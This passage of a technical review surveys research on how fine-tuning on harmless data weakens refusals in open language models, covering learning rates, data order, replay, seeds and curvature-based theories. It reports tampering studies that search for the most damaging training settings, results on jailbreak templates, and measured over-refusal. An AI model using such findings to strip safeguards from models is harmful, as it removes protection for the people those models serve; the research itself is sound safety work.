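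One reason for the disagreement is that the same learning rate means different things in the two methods. LoRA's matrix $B$ starts at zero, so the first update can change only $B$. If the software uses the common random initialization for $A$, and the optimizer is AdamW, the first update changes a typical entry of the full weight matrix by about

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{3rd}}\,\eta$$

where $d$ is the number of inputs to the matrix and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Full fine-tuning changes the entry by about $\eta$.

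Zhang, Liu and colleagues used a rank of $r = 16$ and a scale of $\alpha = 32$. For a matrix with 2,304 inputs, the width of Gemma-2-2B, the factor in front of $\eta$ is 0.096. Their LoRA learning rate of $2\times10^{-4}$ therefore gave a first change of about $1.9\times10^{-5}$. Their full fine-tuning used a rate of $2\times10^{-5}$, so the two runs began with steps of almost the same size. They also ended with almost the same harmful compliance. However, the calculation covers only the first step, and one pair of results cannot show that equal steps cause equal damage.

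Guo and colleagues used a LoRA learning rate four times their full fine-tuning rate. For a model as wide as Llama-3.1-8B, with the same rank and scale as in the Gemma experiment, that would make LoRA's first step only 0.29 times as long as full fine-tuning's. LoRA may therefore have looked safe after 100 examples partly because it had changed the model less. The larger loss after 5,000 examples fits this explanation.

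*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) shows how much a fair choice of learning rate can matter. It compared LoRA and full fine-tuning for training a classifier to recognize unsafe prompts, with 15 seeds for each method. In the first test, full fine-tuning scored about two points higher, but the result was inconclusive. The researchers then selected a learning rate for each method on separate data and repeated the test. LoRA scored 84.45% and full fine-tuning 84.07%, which counted as equivalent within one percentage point. LoRA's standard deviation across seeds also fell from 1.99 to 0.65 points. These scores measure how well the classifier learned its task, not refusal, but a poor choice of learning rate can distort a comparison of refusal in the same way.

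Results vary just as widely when only LoRA is considered, so knowing that a developer used it is not enough to predict its effect on refusals. *HyperSafe* (2026) reports that LoRA training raised average harmful answer rates from 1–5% to 19–31%, with the largest increases after training on instruction-following and commonsense data. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), by contrast, LoRA training on harmless data raised a 3-billion-weight Llama model's refusal rate from 82% to 95%.

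### More examples and more epochs

Training for less time helps only if the damage to the model's refusals builds up gradually. In Qi and colleagues' experiments with SAMSum and SQL Create Context, most of the damage happened in the first ten steps, so stopping after one epoch instead of three would have been too late to prevent most of it.

*Skin-Deep* (2026) found even more abrupt changes when it varied the number of harmless examples used for LoRA training. The table gives harmful compliance for five of its seven models.

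| Model | Before training | 5 examples | 10 examples | 200 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 4% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2% | 0% | 100% | 68% |
| Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 4% | 80% | 100% | 100% |

Three of these models kept their refusals after five examples and lost them completely after ten. Most other results are far less extreme. Guo and colleagues' Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, answered only 2.4% of harmful requests after LoRA training on 100 examples. The number of examples cannot explain this gap, so the training settings, the choice of examples or the judge must have had a large effect.

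Larger data sets do not always do much more damage than smaller ones. On the five-point harmfulness scale that Guan and colleagues used, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 1.61 after training on all of Dolly and 1.21 after training on 100 random examples. The standard deviations were 0.29 and 0.11, so the true difference may be small.

Adding epochs also had inconsistent effects. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tried one to five epochs, and held-out loss stopped improving after about two. Runs of different lengths increased harmful compliance by similar amounts, or sometimes produced more irrelevant or nonsensical answers. In some other experiments, early damage later receded. Developers therefore cannot assume that the shortest run is the safest, and should test the model at several points during training.

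### Comparing runs that have learned equally well

In many of these comparisons, the safer run may simply have learned less. In *DataRx*, for example, the higher learning rate usually improved task accuracy too. If one run reaches 60% accuracy with 3% harmful compliance and another reaches 80% with 15%, the results do not show which settings are better. A fairer comparison would save both models at several points during training, find where each first reaches 60% accuracy, and measure refusal at that point.

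In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried 40 combinations of training settings for each model and type of training, looking for those that did the most damage. They kept only runs in which the score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell by no more than 10% of its original value. Without this limit, the search could select models that no longer worked properly, as in one case where Qwen3-8B's score fell from 59% to 18%.

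Within the MMLU-Pro limit, the worst settings for training on harmless data gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct an average harmfulness score of 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on harmless data can therefore weaken refusal without destroying general ability. But a model that had learned nothing from the new data would also meet the limit, so runs within it may differ in what they learned. Hossain and colleagues searched for the worst settings, while Kim and colleagues searched for safe ones. A typical developer's result probably lies between the two.

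Qi and colleagues' SAMSum runs are the best evidence that a model can learn nearly as much while keeping its refusals. Their constrained loss with warm-up kept nearly all of the refusals and lowered the summarization score by only 1.6 points, so most of the damage in the ordinary run was unnecessary for learning to summarize.

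## Data order and random seed

"Order" means three things in this research: how software shuffles the examples within a run, the sequence in which a model learns several tasks, and whether safety examples come before, during or after the task examples. One study tested three tasks in every possible order and found large effects on refusal. Several others varied the timing of safety data, but some measured bias or toxicity instead of refusal. The evidence on shuffling is the least direct, because changing a run's seed usually changes more than the order of the examples. Most of these results come from open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

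### The sequence of tasks

In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on three harmless tasks (writing code, summarizing German text and answering science questions), one after another, in all six possible orders. Each task had 5,000 examples, and training used LoRA for three epochs per task. The table shows harmful compliance on 240 HarmBench requests at the end of each sequence.

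| Order of tasks | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.8% | 52.1% |
| Code, summaries, science | 43.3% | 76.2% |
| Summaries, code, science | 52.1% | 74.6% |
| Code, science, summaries | 33.8% | 73.8% |
| Science, code, summaries | 27.9% | 62.5% |
| Summaries, science, code | 24.6% | 67.1% |
| Science, summaries, code | 19.6% | 57.9% |

Every order raised harmful compliance in both models, but by very different amounts. All the orders used the same 15,000 examples, so differences in the examples cannot explain the gap of more than 32 points between the best and worst Llama results. Chance is also unlikely to explain it. When the researchers trained on code, then summaries, then science with three different seeds, the standard deviation was 2.5 points for Llama and 1.3 for Mistral.

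The last task strongly influenced harmful compliance. Llama's rate averaged 47.7% when science questions came last, 30.8% when summaries did and 22.1% when code did. Mistral had the same ranking with smaller gaps, which shrank further when the researchers repeated its runs with another seed.

For Llama, the effect of a task also depended on the earlier training. Science questions raised harmful compliance only from 5.8% to 10.4% when they came first, but added 13 and 22 points in the two sequences where they came last. A developer who tested the science data only on the original Llama model could have badly underestimated its effect on a model that had already been fine-tuned. For Mistral, science questions added 13 points when they came first and only 4 and 8 when they came last, perhaps because the model was already answering most harmful requests by then.

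Training on code raised harmful compliance in both models when code came first, and lowered it in all four runs where code came last, by up to 15 points. These drops don't necessarily mean the models began to refuse again, because a useless response to a harmful request also counts as harmless on this measure.

Dividing training into stages may affect how much harmful compliance rises, even when the task stays the same. The researchers split 5,000 code examples into three parts and trained on each part in turn, with about as many updates as in a single stage. Llama's harmful compliance rose by 22.9 points, compared with 24.6 points after one stage of code training. Mistral's rose by 17.5 points, compared with 7.1. Each new stage restarts the learning-rate schedule and adds a new LoRA update, which might explain the difference for Mistral, but there was only one run of each kind.

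### Replay and distillation

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tested two ways to protect refusal during these sequences. They mixed the same 500 safety examples into the data for every task. Of these, 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal, and 150 paired a harmless request that resembles a harmful one with a helpful answer. The loss was

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + b\,L_{\text{replay}} + a\,\overline{(z_\theta - z_0)^2}$$

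Here $L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary loss on the task examples and $L_{\text{replay}}$ is the same loss on the safety examples. The last term compares the logits of the model in training, $z_\theta$, with those of the original model, $z_0$, on the safety examples. Logits are the scores that a model converts into next-token probabilities. The bar means an average over answer positions and the whole vocabulary.

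Setting $b=1$ and $a=0$ gives replay, which trains the model to write the supplied refusals and answers. Setting $b=0$ and $a=1$ gives distillation, which trains the model to keep its original predictions on the safety examples. Distillation is similar to a KL penalty computed on safety prompts instead of task prompts.

The next table gives averages over three of the six orders. The over-refusal figures come from OR-Bench-hard, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

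| Training | Llama, harmful compliance | Llama, over-refusal | Mistral, harmful compliance | Mistral, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 72.4% | 52.1% | 13.0% |
| Tasks only | 38.3% | 11.1% | 69.6% | 3.9% |
| Replay | 1.2% | 77.2% | 1.0% | 66.4% |
| Distillation | 4.9% | 74.9% | 46.7% | 18.1% |
| Both | 1.4% | 72.3% | 7.1% | 60.5% |

Replay made both models comply with fewer harmful requests than they had before any fine-tuning, but Mistral also began to refuse two-thirds of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-hard. Llama already refused most of them, so its over-refusal is easier to see on XSTest, where it rose from 4.8% to 24.9%. Scores on the three tasks stayed about the same with every method, so a developer who checked only task performance would have missed the over-refusal.

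The size of the effect on Mistral is surprising, because the researchers had kept only harmful requests that the original model already refused. However, the models saw each safety example nine times over the full sequence, which may have taught them to refuse too broadly. Using equal numbers of harmful and harmless safety examples reduced Mistral's over-refusal by 11 and 15 points in the two orders the researchers tested, but raised its harmful compliance by 6 and 1 points.

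Distillation kept each model close to its original behavior. This worked well for Llama's refusals of harmful requests, but it also preserved Llama's over-refusal and most of Mistral's harmful compliance. The better method therefore depends partly on how well the starting model behaves.

With both terms in the loss, the order of tasks had almost no effect on harmful compliance. Across all six orders, the final rate was between 0.8% and 2.1% for Llama and between 6.2% and 8.8% for Mistral. Replay alone also gave low rates in all three orders tested. However, rates this close to zero have little room to vary. Over-refusal still differed between orders. With both terms, it ranged from 56.0% to 67.8% for Mistral and from 66.6% to 76.8% for Llama.

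### The refusal direction after replay

Some researchers track refusal through a model's refusal direction, the difference between its average internal states on harmful and on harmless requests. If refusal depended on this direction alone, a model that kept it unchanged should also keep refusing. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compared the direction in each final model with the original one, using a similarity score that equals 1 when the two are identical. They then removed the direction from the model's internal states and counted how many refusals disappeared.

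| Model and training | Similarity to original direction | Harmful compliance | Refusals lost after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, tasks only | 0.891 | 38.3% | 65% |
| Llama, replay | 0.827 | 1.2% | 6% |
| Llama, distillation | 0.995 | 4.9% | 71% |
| Mistral, tasks only | 0.737 | 69.6% | None (refusals increased) |
| Mistral, replay | 0.718 | 1.0% | 19% |
| Mistral, distillation | 0.976 | 46.7% | 32% |

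Keeping the direction did not predict which model was safer. For Mistral, replay and ordinary task training changed the direction by almost the same amount, but one model answered 1.0% of harmful requests and the other 69.6%. A developer who monitored only this change could not have detected the difference in safety.

The removal test shows that Llama's refusals after replay hardly depended on the measured direction. They may have depended on another direction, or on the same kind of signal in another layer. The researchers removed only one direction per model, measured at a single layer, and tested the result on 60 harmful requests, so they could not tell which.

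### Safety training before or after other training

If the last stage of training has the most influence, safety training should work better after task training than before it. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (Ung, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training the pretrained Llama-2-7B on two tasks in both orders. One was a safety task, such as labeling toxic statements or answering questions without relying on stereotypes, and the other was ordinary question answering.

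In all nine pairs of tasks, the model forgot more of the first task when that was the safety task. On average, its safety score fell by 17.9 points after training on the ordinary task, while its score on the ordinary task fell by 3.8 points after safety training. The drop in safety score ranged from 0.8 to 46.9 points. It was smallest for a task that required free-form replies, so some of the larger drops may reflect interference between tasks with similar question-and-answer formats.

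None of these tasks trained or measured refusal. Ung and colleagues avoided a chat model because its refusals would have complicated the results. The experiment supports the general idea that later training weakens earlier safety training, but it cannot show how many refusals a developer would preserve by changing the order.

Preference training similarly favors the most recent goal. *OrthAlign* (2025) presents a method for training on several goals in turn while limiting interference between them. With this method, the model still gave harmless answers more often when harmlessness came second (92.7%) than when it came first (88.1%). Its win rate for helpfulness was 61.9% when harmlessness came second and 71.1% when it came first.

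Finishing with safety training can quickly teach a model to refuse everything. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, trained five models only on refusals. Three were refusing more than 80% of harmless Arabic prompts within 10 steps, and the other two within 30. Adding helpful answers to the training data made the models more selective, but the best proportion of helpful answers differed between models.

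Zbib and colleagues also tried to test four orders within these mixed data sets: harmless examples first, refusals first, the two interleaved, and everything in random order. Random order gave the best separation between harmful and harmless prompts in 4 of 15 comparisons, about what chance would produce. However, the training software reshuffled the files by default, so training may never have followed the intended orders. The experiment therefore cannot show whether order matters, and a developer who wants a particular order needs to check that the software keeps it.

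### Alternating safety and task training

Another option is to switch back and forth between safety and task data. Huang, Hu and colleagues, in *Lisa*, first trained the pretrained Llama-2-7B on safe answers, then alternated short periods of safety training with longer periods of task training. They found that the weights moved too far during each period, so that learning from one data set undid some of what the model had learned from the other. Their method, Lisa, adds a penalty on this movement:

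$$L_{\text{current}}(\theta) + \frac{\rho}{2}\lVert \theta - \theta_{\text{switch}} \rVert^2$$

$L_{\text{current}}$ is the loss on the data set in use, $\theta_{\text{switch}}$ is the weights at the last switch, and $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike a KL penalty, this penalty acts directly on the weights.

The table shows results after training on sentiment classification of movie reviews. A moderation model judged the answers to harmful requests.

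| Method | Harmful answers, clean task data | Harmful answers, 10% harmful data | Task accuracy, 10% harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.6% | 51.6% | 95.0% |
| Alternation, no penalty | 34.3% | 49.0% | 95.2% |
| Safety data mixed in | 33.8% | 43.9% | 95.2% |
| Alternation with penalty (Lisa) | 34.9% | 40.2% | 94.8% |
| Penalty, no safety data | 31.4% | 32.3% | 87.3% |

Lisa clearly helped when a tenth of the training data was harmful. Most of the improvement came from the penalty, since alternation without it lowered the rate of harmful answers by only 2.6 points and worked less well than mixing the safety data into the task data. Alternation worked better with more safety training. The rate fell to 46.0% when Huang and colleagues gave safety and task data 500 steps each per cycle, instead of 100 for safety and 900 for the task, but this leaves fewer steps for the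 task. The penalty without safety data prevented the most harmful answers, but the model learned the task less well.

The clean-data column provides little evidence about whether alternation prevents accidental damage, because this task had done no measurable damage for Lisa to prevent. The rate was about 34% after training only on the safety data and almost the same after ordinary fine-tuning on clean task data.

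### How much results vary with the seed

Differences between data orders or methods are meaningful only if they are larger than the differences between repeated runs. According to *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a seed affects a fine-tuned model mainly through the order of the training batches and the starting values of its parameters (in LoRA, those of the matrix $A$). Some runs also use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the model during training.

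*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* measured the combined effect by repeating each LoRA run with five seeds. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on Alpaca and Dolly, then tested them on the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench. In the most extreme case, Llama trained for four epochs on Dolly fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another.

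Part of that gap came from the test itself. The models chose each token partly at random, so the same model could score differently when retested. With 440 requests and a score near 0.78, this randomness would typically spread five scores over at most about 5 points. Scores also differed between seeds when the models always chose the most likely token, so the training seed had an effect of its own.

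The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned but links to the pretrained versions, so it is unclear which versions the experiments started from. The results may therefore not show how much the seed matters for a model with strong safety training.

Other estimates of the seed's effect vary widely. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found standard deviations of at most 2.5 points in harmful compliance across three seeds, while runs by He and colleagues on 100 GSM8K problems varied far more. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), three seeds of the same setup typically differed by 5 points and at most by 26. Results may be especially sensitive to the seed when the data set is small, because each example has more influence. The range across seeds in one setup cannot serve as a margin of error for another.

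*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* also tested whether the training process weakens refusal regardless of what the model learns. The researchers kept the questions in Alpaca and Dolly, replaced the answers with ones written by Llama-3.2-1B, and trained that same model on them, again with five seeds. Harmfulness ended only slightly above its starting level, and much lower than after training on the original answers. With Dolly, it fell during the first epoch.

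This suggests that random shuffling, LoRA and the compressed weights used in these runs do little damage by themselves. The new content or style of the answers seems to matter more. But training on a model's own answers also changes the weights less, because those answers already have high probability, so the experiment does not separate the effect of unfamiliar answers from the effect of a larger update.

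### Shuffling alone

None of the seed comparisons above isolated the effect of shuffling, which requires keeping the starting weights fixed and changing only the order of the examples. *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (Sweeney, 2026) explains why order alone can affect the result.

Suppose a model takes $K$ small steps of plain gradient descent. If the gradients barely change along the way, the total movement is approximately

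$$-\eta\,(g_1 + g_2 + \cdots + g_K)$$

and the order makes almost no difference, because a sum is the same in any order. AdamW's running average of past gradients changes this. In a simplified optimizer with only this average, the gradient at position $r$ contributes

$$-\eta\,(1-\beta^{K-r+1})\,g_r$$

where $\beta$ sets how slowly the average forgets. With $\beta = 0.9$ and 16 steps, the first gradient has 81% of its full effect by the end and the last has only 10%. In the middle of a run, later steps apply most of the rest. At the end of a run there are no later steps, so the final examples have less influence through this mechanism than they otherwise would.

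Sweeney trained Llama-3.2-1B with LoRA on two mixtures of math and code, using 25 shuffles of each. At a learning rate of $2\times10^{-4}$, the average difference in loss between the mixtures was 0.0013, while shuffling alone gave a standard deviation of 0.0042. A researcher who compared one run of each mixture would have misjudged which had the lower average loss about 44% of the time. At a quarter of that learning rate, the standard deviation was about a quarter as large, which fits the theory. However, these differences in loss were tiny, and Sweeney did not measure refusal.

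*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) offers a rough comparison between data order and starting weights. In its small pretraining runs, the standard deviation in loss was 0.0072 when only the data order changed, 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed and 0.0082 when both did. Either source of randomness alone was therefore enough to produce most of the variation.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test involving refusal in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started with 75 pretrained models of 1 billion weights, made from 25 collections of text with three pretraining seeds each. They then put every model through the same SFT and DPO, including safety data, with two different seeds. These seeds changed only the order of the examples, because the training used no dropout and added no new random weights.

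Chang and colleagues gave each of the resulting 150 models about 3,200 jailbreak prompts, repeating each prompt 20 times, and recorded how often the model failed to refuse it. They then measured how closely these rates matched between models, correcting for random variation in the answers.

| What differed between two models | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Order of post-training examples | 0.984 |
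| Pretraining seed, same text | 0.811 |
| Pretraining seed and text | 0.779 |

Reshuffling the post-training data barely changed which jailbreaks worked. Repeating pretraining on the same text with a different seed had a much larger effect, almost as large as using different text. The same template was the most effective of 91 for both models in 67% of pairs that differed only in post-training order, but in only 27% of pairs that also differed in pretraining seed. Jailbreak results from one model are therefore a poor predictor of results from another model pretrained separately on the same data.

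Shuffling had a larger effect on the overall rate at which the models failed to refuse. It accounted for 19% of the variation in this rate between models, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 49% for the choice of text. The paper's figures imply that a new shuffle typically changed the rate by about 2 percentage points. The judge overstated the rates, averaging 52.8% where a check against human labels suggested 27.8%. But human labels for four of the models confirmed that models from the same pretraining run resembled each other more.

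These results come from reshuffling data that taught the models to refuse, so they do not show how much reshuffling harmless data would change refusal in a model that is already aligned. They also include a small amount of randomness that no seed controls, because GPUs do not always add numbers in the same order. In short tests, two post-training runs with identical seeds had the same loss for two steps and then began to differ. When Chang and colleagues repeated a full pretraining run with its original seed, the correlation between the resulting models averaged 0.844. This was much closer to the correlation between models from separate pretraining runs than to the correlation between models that shared a pretraining run.

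## Why small parameter changes can have large effects

A small change to a model's weights can greatly weaken its refusals if it points in one of the few directions to which refusal is most sensitive. A random change of the same size would almost never weaken them. Researchers have proposed several partly conflicting explanations for why training on harmless data moves the weights in the sensitive directions. Their evidence comes from open models with 1.7 to 13 billion weights.

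### Curvature and the cost of a step

One way to measure a loss of safety is the KL divergence between an aligned model's answers to harmful requests and the fine-tuned model's answers. The divergence is zero before training and can never be negative, so it has no slope at the starting point. For a small weight change $\Delta$, it therefore depends mainly on curvature:

$$\text{loss of safety} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\mathsf T} F\, \Delta$$

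The Fisher matrix $F$ gives the curvature in every direction. It is the average of $s s^{\mathsf T}$ over answers sampled from the aligned model, where $s$ is the gradient of an answer's log-probability.

For a step of length $\delta$ along a direction with curvature $\lambda$, the formula becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\delta^2$. For a step of 0.1, this gives a divergence of 0.5 where the curvature is 100, but only 0.00005 where it is 0.01. Under the bound from Jung and colleagues, harmful compliance can rise by up to 50 percentage points in the first case and by at most half a point in the second.

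### Why a random step should be harmless

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, calculated the average cost of a step of length $\delta$ in a random direction, for a model with $n$ weights:

$$\frac{\delta^2}{2n}\,\mathrm{Tr}(F)$$

The trace, $\mathrm{Tr}(F)$, is the sum of the curvatures over $n$ perpendicular directions. Suppose a model has 8 billion weights, with a curvature of 100 in 100 directions and zero in the rest. The trace is then 10,000, and a step of length 0.1 in a random direction has an effect of about 0.000000006 on average. A step of the same length along one of the 100 sensitive directions has an effect of 0.5, which is 80 million times as large.

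Experiments confirm that random weight changes have little effect on safety. In *Lost in Refusal*, random changes as large as the learned ones barely affected unsafe answers. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, tested much larger changes by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the weights of Qwen2.5-7B. They concluded with 99% confidence that over 90% of random directions leave the model's AdvBench safety score intact at that scale.

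In a model with about 7 billion weights, such a change has a length of more than 800. Qi and colleagues raised the harmfulness rate of Llama-2-7b-Chat to 50% with five AdamW steps, which cannot have moved the weights by much more than 20. These are different models, but length alone clearly does not determine the damage.

### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, measured how a model's refusals change as random changes to its weights get larger. They tested four chat models of 7 to 8 billion weights from the Llama, Mistral and Vicuna families. For each model, they picked a random direction, scaled it to match the size of the weights in each layer, and moved the weights by up to half that amount forward or backward along it. At each of 20 points, they gave the model 80 AdvBench requests and counted refusals by keyword.

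All four models kept refusing when their parameters changed slightly, then abruptly stopped as the changes grew. Peng and colleagues call the safe region a "safety basin". A model can leave the basin and still give coherent answers. Halfway to the end of the tested range in one direction, Llama-2-7B-chat began to give guidelines for making computer viruses but still solved an arithmetic problem correctly. It wrote nonsense only at the far ends of the range. Llama-2-13B-chat had a wider basin than the 7B version.

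The sharp edge is compatible with the smooth quadratic formula because the two describe different quantities. Chen and colleagues found that scores based on probabilities change smoothly, and that a basin appears mainly when each written answer is scored as either a success or a failure. In the tests by Peng and colleagues, the models always chose the most likely token. If the probability of opening with a refusal falls from 99% to 51%, the model still refuses, but at 49% it may comply. Chen and colleagues argue that this threshold is only part of the explanation, because the wording of answers often changed inside the basin while the answers stayed correct.

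They also compared random directions with the directions that training takes, stretching every change to the same length.

| Direction of change in Qwen2.5-7B | Effect as the change grows |
|---|---|
| Random | Safety holds over a wide range, then collapses |
| Toward an official, further-trained version | Similar to random |
| Toward a version trained on Alpaca | Narrower range and a sharper edge |
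| Toward a version trained for 10 steps on harmful data | Safety collapses quickly, while other abilities last |
| Chosen to do the most damage | All abilities collapse at the smallest change tested |

Ordinary fine-tuning on Alpaca therefore moves a model in a worse direction than chance would, though a much better one than the worst available.

Chen and colleagues tried to turn the basin into a practical safeguard. They derived a safety guarantee that covers any kind of fine-tuning, for a model that adds random noise to its weights before answering. In their example, with a noise level of 0.003 and a safety score of 90%, the guaranteed score falls to 50% once training has moved the weights a Euclidean distance of 0.0038. A single full AdamW step at a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$ moves 7 billion weights a distance of about 1.7, more than 400 times as far, so the guarantee, though correct,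 covers almost no real training.

Peng and colleagues proposed a score called VISAGE to measure how well a model's safety will withstand fine-tuning. It averages the model's safety over random changes to its parameters. Llama-2-7B-chat scored 85.3 and Vicuna-7B-v1.5 scored 73.3. After training on ten harmful examples, Llama complied with 85.2% of harmful requests and Vicuna with 89.2%. The scores ranked the models correctly, but the comparison covers only two models, and Llama complied almost as often as Vicuna despite its higher score. Peng and colleagues did not test fine-tuning on harmless data.

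### How curvature could bend training toward harm

A basin with an edge doesn't explain why harmless data push a model toward that edge. Springer and colleagues propose an explanation that rests on three conditions:

1. Refusal depends strongly on only a few directions, which have high curvature.
2. At the start, the fine-tuning gradient has almost no component in those directions.
3. The curvature of the fine-tuning loss turns the gradient toward them as training proceeds.

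A model with only two weights, $x$ and $y$, shows how this could work. Suppose refusal depends only on $y$, with a curvature of 100, and the fine-tuning loss is $-x - xy$. Both weights start at zero. At first the loss falls only along $x$, so training looks safe. But as $x$ grows, the term $-xy$ makes it useful to increase $y$ too. After a short training time $t$, $x$ is about $t$ and $y$ is about $t^2/2$, so the loss of safety is

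$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 100\cdot\left(\tfrac{t^2}{2}\right)^2 = 12.5\,t^4$$

This is 0.00125 at $t = 0.1$ and 0.02 at $t = 0.2$, an increase of 16 times.

The general argument has the same form. If $g$ is the fine-tuning gradient at the start and $H$ is the curvature matrix of the fine-tuning loss, the weights move by approximately

$$-t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,H g$$

The second condition makes the first term nearly harmless, and the third gives the second term a substantial component in the sensitive directions. Squaring that component gives a lower bound on the loss of safety that grows as $t^4$, so doubling the training time $t$ multiplies the bound by 16. The actual loss stays above this bound but may grow at a different rate.

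The result also assumes that the aligned model already behaves ideally on the safety task, although an appendix weakens this requirement. It covers only the early part of a run and treats training as plain gradient descent with infinitely small steps, whereas real fine-tuning uses AdamW, random batches and finite steps. The damage that Springer and colleagues call "structurally inevitable" is inevitable only when all these conditions hold.

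The proof also has a gap. It subtracts an error term of order $t^3$ from the $t^4$ term. When $t is small enough, $t^3$ is larger than $t^4$, so the bound can become negative and guarantee nothing. It may be possible to close the gap if the starting direction has exactly zero curvature. The cubic term along that direction must then also be zero, because otherwise the divergence would be negative on one side of the starting point. The proof would still have to show that the other error terms of order $t^4$ do not cancel the damage.

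### What the experiments on this theory check

Springer and colleagues tested parts of the theory on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B. They first estimated the Fisher matrix for each module from the gradients of 100 safe answers, and found that a few directions accounted for most of the curvature. This supports the first condition, but the method guarantees part of the result. An estimate built from 100 gradients can have nonzero curvature in at most 100 of the 4,096 directions the researchers kept, so only the steep decline within those 100 is informative.

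They then calculated an overlap score, $\Delta^{\mathsf T} F \Delta$, from the weight changes of fine-tuned models. This is the quadratic formula without the factor of one half. With full fine-tuning, the score was generally higher for harmful data and for bad medical or financial advice than for ordinary harmless data. With LoRA, the score had no clear relationship to harmfulness.

The exceptions matter most for benign fine-tuning, where the overlap score failed to predict some of the accidental damage that the theory is meant to explain. The 100 Alpaca examples selected by He and colleagues raised the harmfulness of Llama-3.2-3B from 1.11 to 3.70 on a five-point scale, about as much as bad medical advice did (3.65), but their overlap score was not clearly distinguishable from those of the harmless data sets. In Qwen3-1.7B, 100 random math problems raised harmfulness from 1.24 to 3.42, even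 though the paper describes the overlap of such data as low.

The theory requires the gradient to turn toward sensitive directions during training and damage to grow as the fourth power of time $t$, but the experiments measured neither. A direct test would track movement in the sensitive directions over the first training steps and check whether it grows in proportion to $t$ or to $t^2$.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues offer evidence for a simpler explanation in *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing* (2025), which is that weight changes that improve a model at a task can also make harmful answers more likely. While training Llama-2 on Alpaca, they compared the direction of weight change that improves the task with the direction that makes harmful answers more likely and safe ones less likely. The similarity, on a scale from −1 to 1, was above 0.3 in many layers and at many points in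 training. Two random directions in a layer of 200 million weights would typically have a similarity below 0.0001.

If that overlap exists from the start, training moves the model toward harm immediately, with no bending needed. Springer et al. acknowledge this case, in which the damage grows as $t^2$, so doubling the training time quadruples it. But the evidence does not refute their second condition, because a direction that makes harmful answers more likely may not have high Fisher curvature. He et al. also found much weaker similarities for individual examples, so the result depends on what researchers compare.

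### Changes in the last layers

To look for the damage inside the model, Guo and colleagues gave some copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra training on 256 or about 10,000 refusals, then trained each copy on 100 Alpaca examples. The copy with 256 extra refusals had the highest harmful compliance rate, 85.7%. A separate comparison tested whether the choice of examples mattered, including the 100 examples with the lowest gradient similarity to harmful data and the 100 with the lowest scores on Guan and colleagues' outlier measure.

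| Extra refusals | Before | Random examples | Lowest similarity | Lowest outlier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| 256 | 0% | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| About 10,000 | 0% | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Every subset did great damage, so refusal can collapse without conflict with safety gradients. But the low-ranked examples did less damage than random ones in five of six comparisons, by up to 29 points, so the paper's introduction is wrong to call the damage comparable.

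Guo and colleagues say that general ability suffered much less than refusal. This fits Qwen2.5-7B, whose harmful compliance rose from 7.3% to 63.6% while its MMLU score fell by only 4.6 points. It fits Llama less well, since fine-tuning on the same 100 examples lowered Llama's MMLU scores by 14 to 16 points and so damaged its general ability too.

Guo and colleagues measured curvature using the gradients of refusals to 100 harmful requests and took the largest value in each module. The extra refusal training had lowered this value about a hundredfold in most layers. After the model was trained on 100 Alpaca examples, the value fell further in the middle layers but rose 11.2-fold in one module of the final layer. The same measurement on science questions rose only 1.2-fold in that module. They conclude that fine-tuning disrupts a late step that turns the recognition of a harmful request into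 a refusal.

The rise may partly restate the fact that the model had stopped refusing. The true Fisher matrix averages over the model's own answers, but this estimate always uses a refusal as the answer. Suppose a model has only two possible openings and refuses with probability $p$. The two quantities are then proportional to

$$\text{estimate: } (1-p)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{true value: } p(1-p)$$

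If $p$ falls from 0.90 to 0.67, the estimate rises about 11-fold while the true curvature rises only 2.5-fold. The same effect could explain much of the earlier flattening, since raising $p$ from 0.90 to 0.99 lowers the estimate a hundredfold. But it cannot easily explain why curvature rose in the last layer and fell in the middle ones, because a change in $p$ alone should affect all layers in a similar way. Guo and colleagues give the true definition in an appendix but do not discuss this discrepancy.

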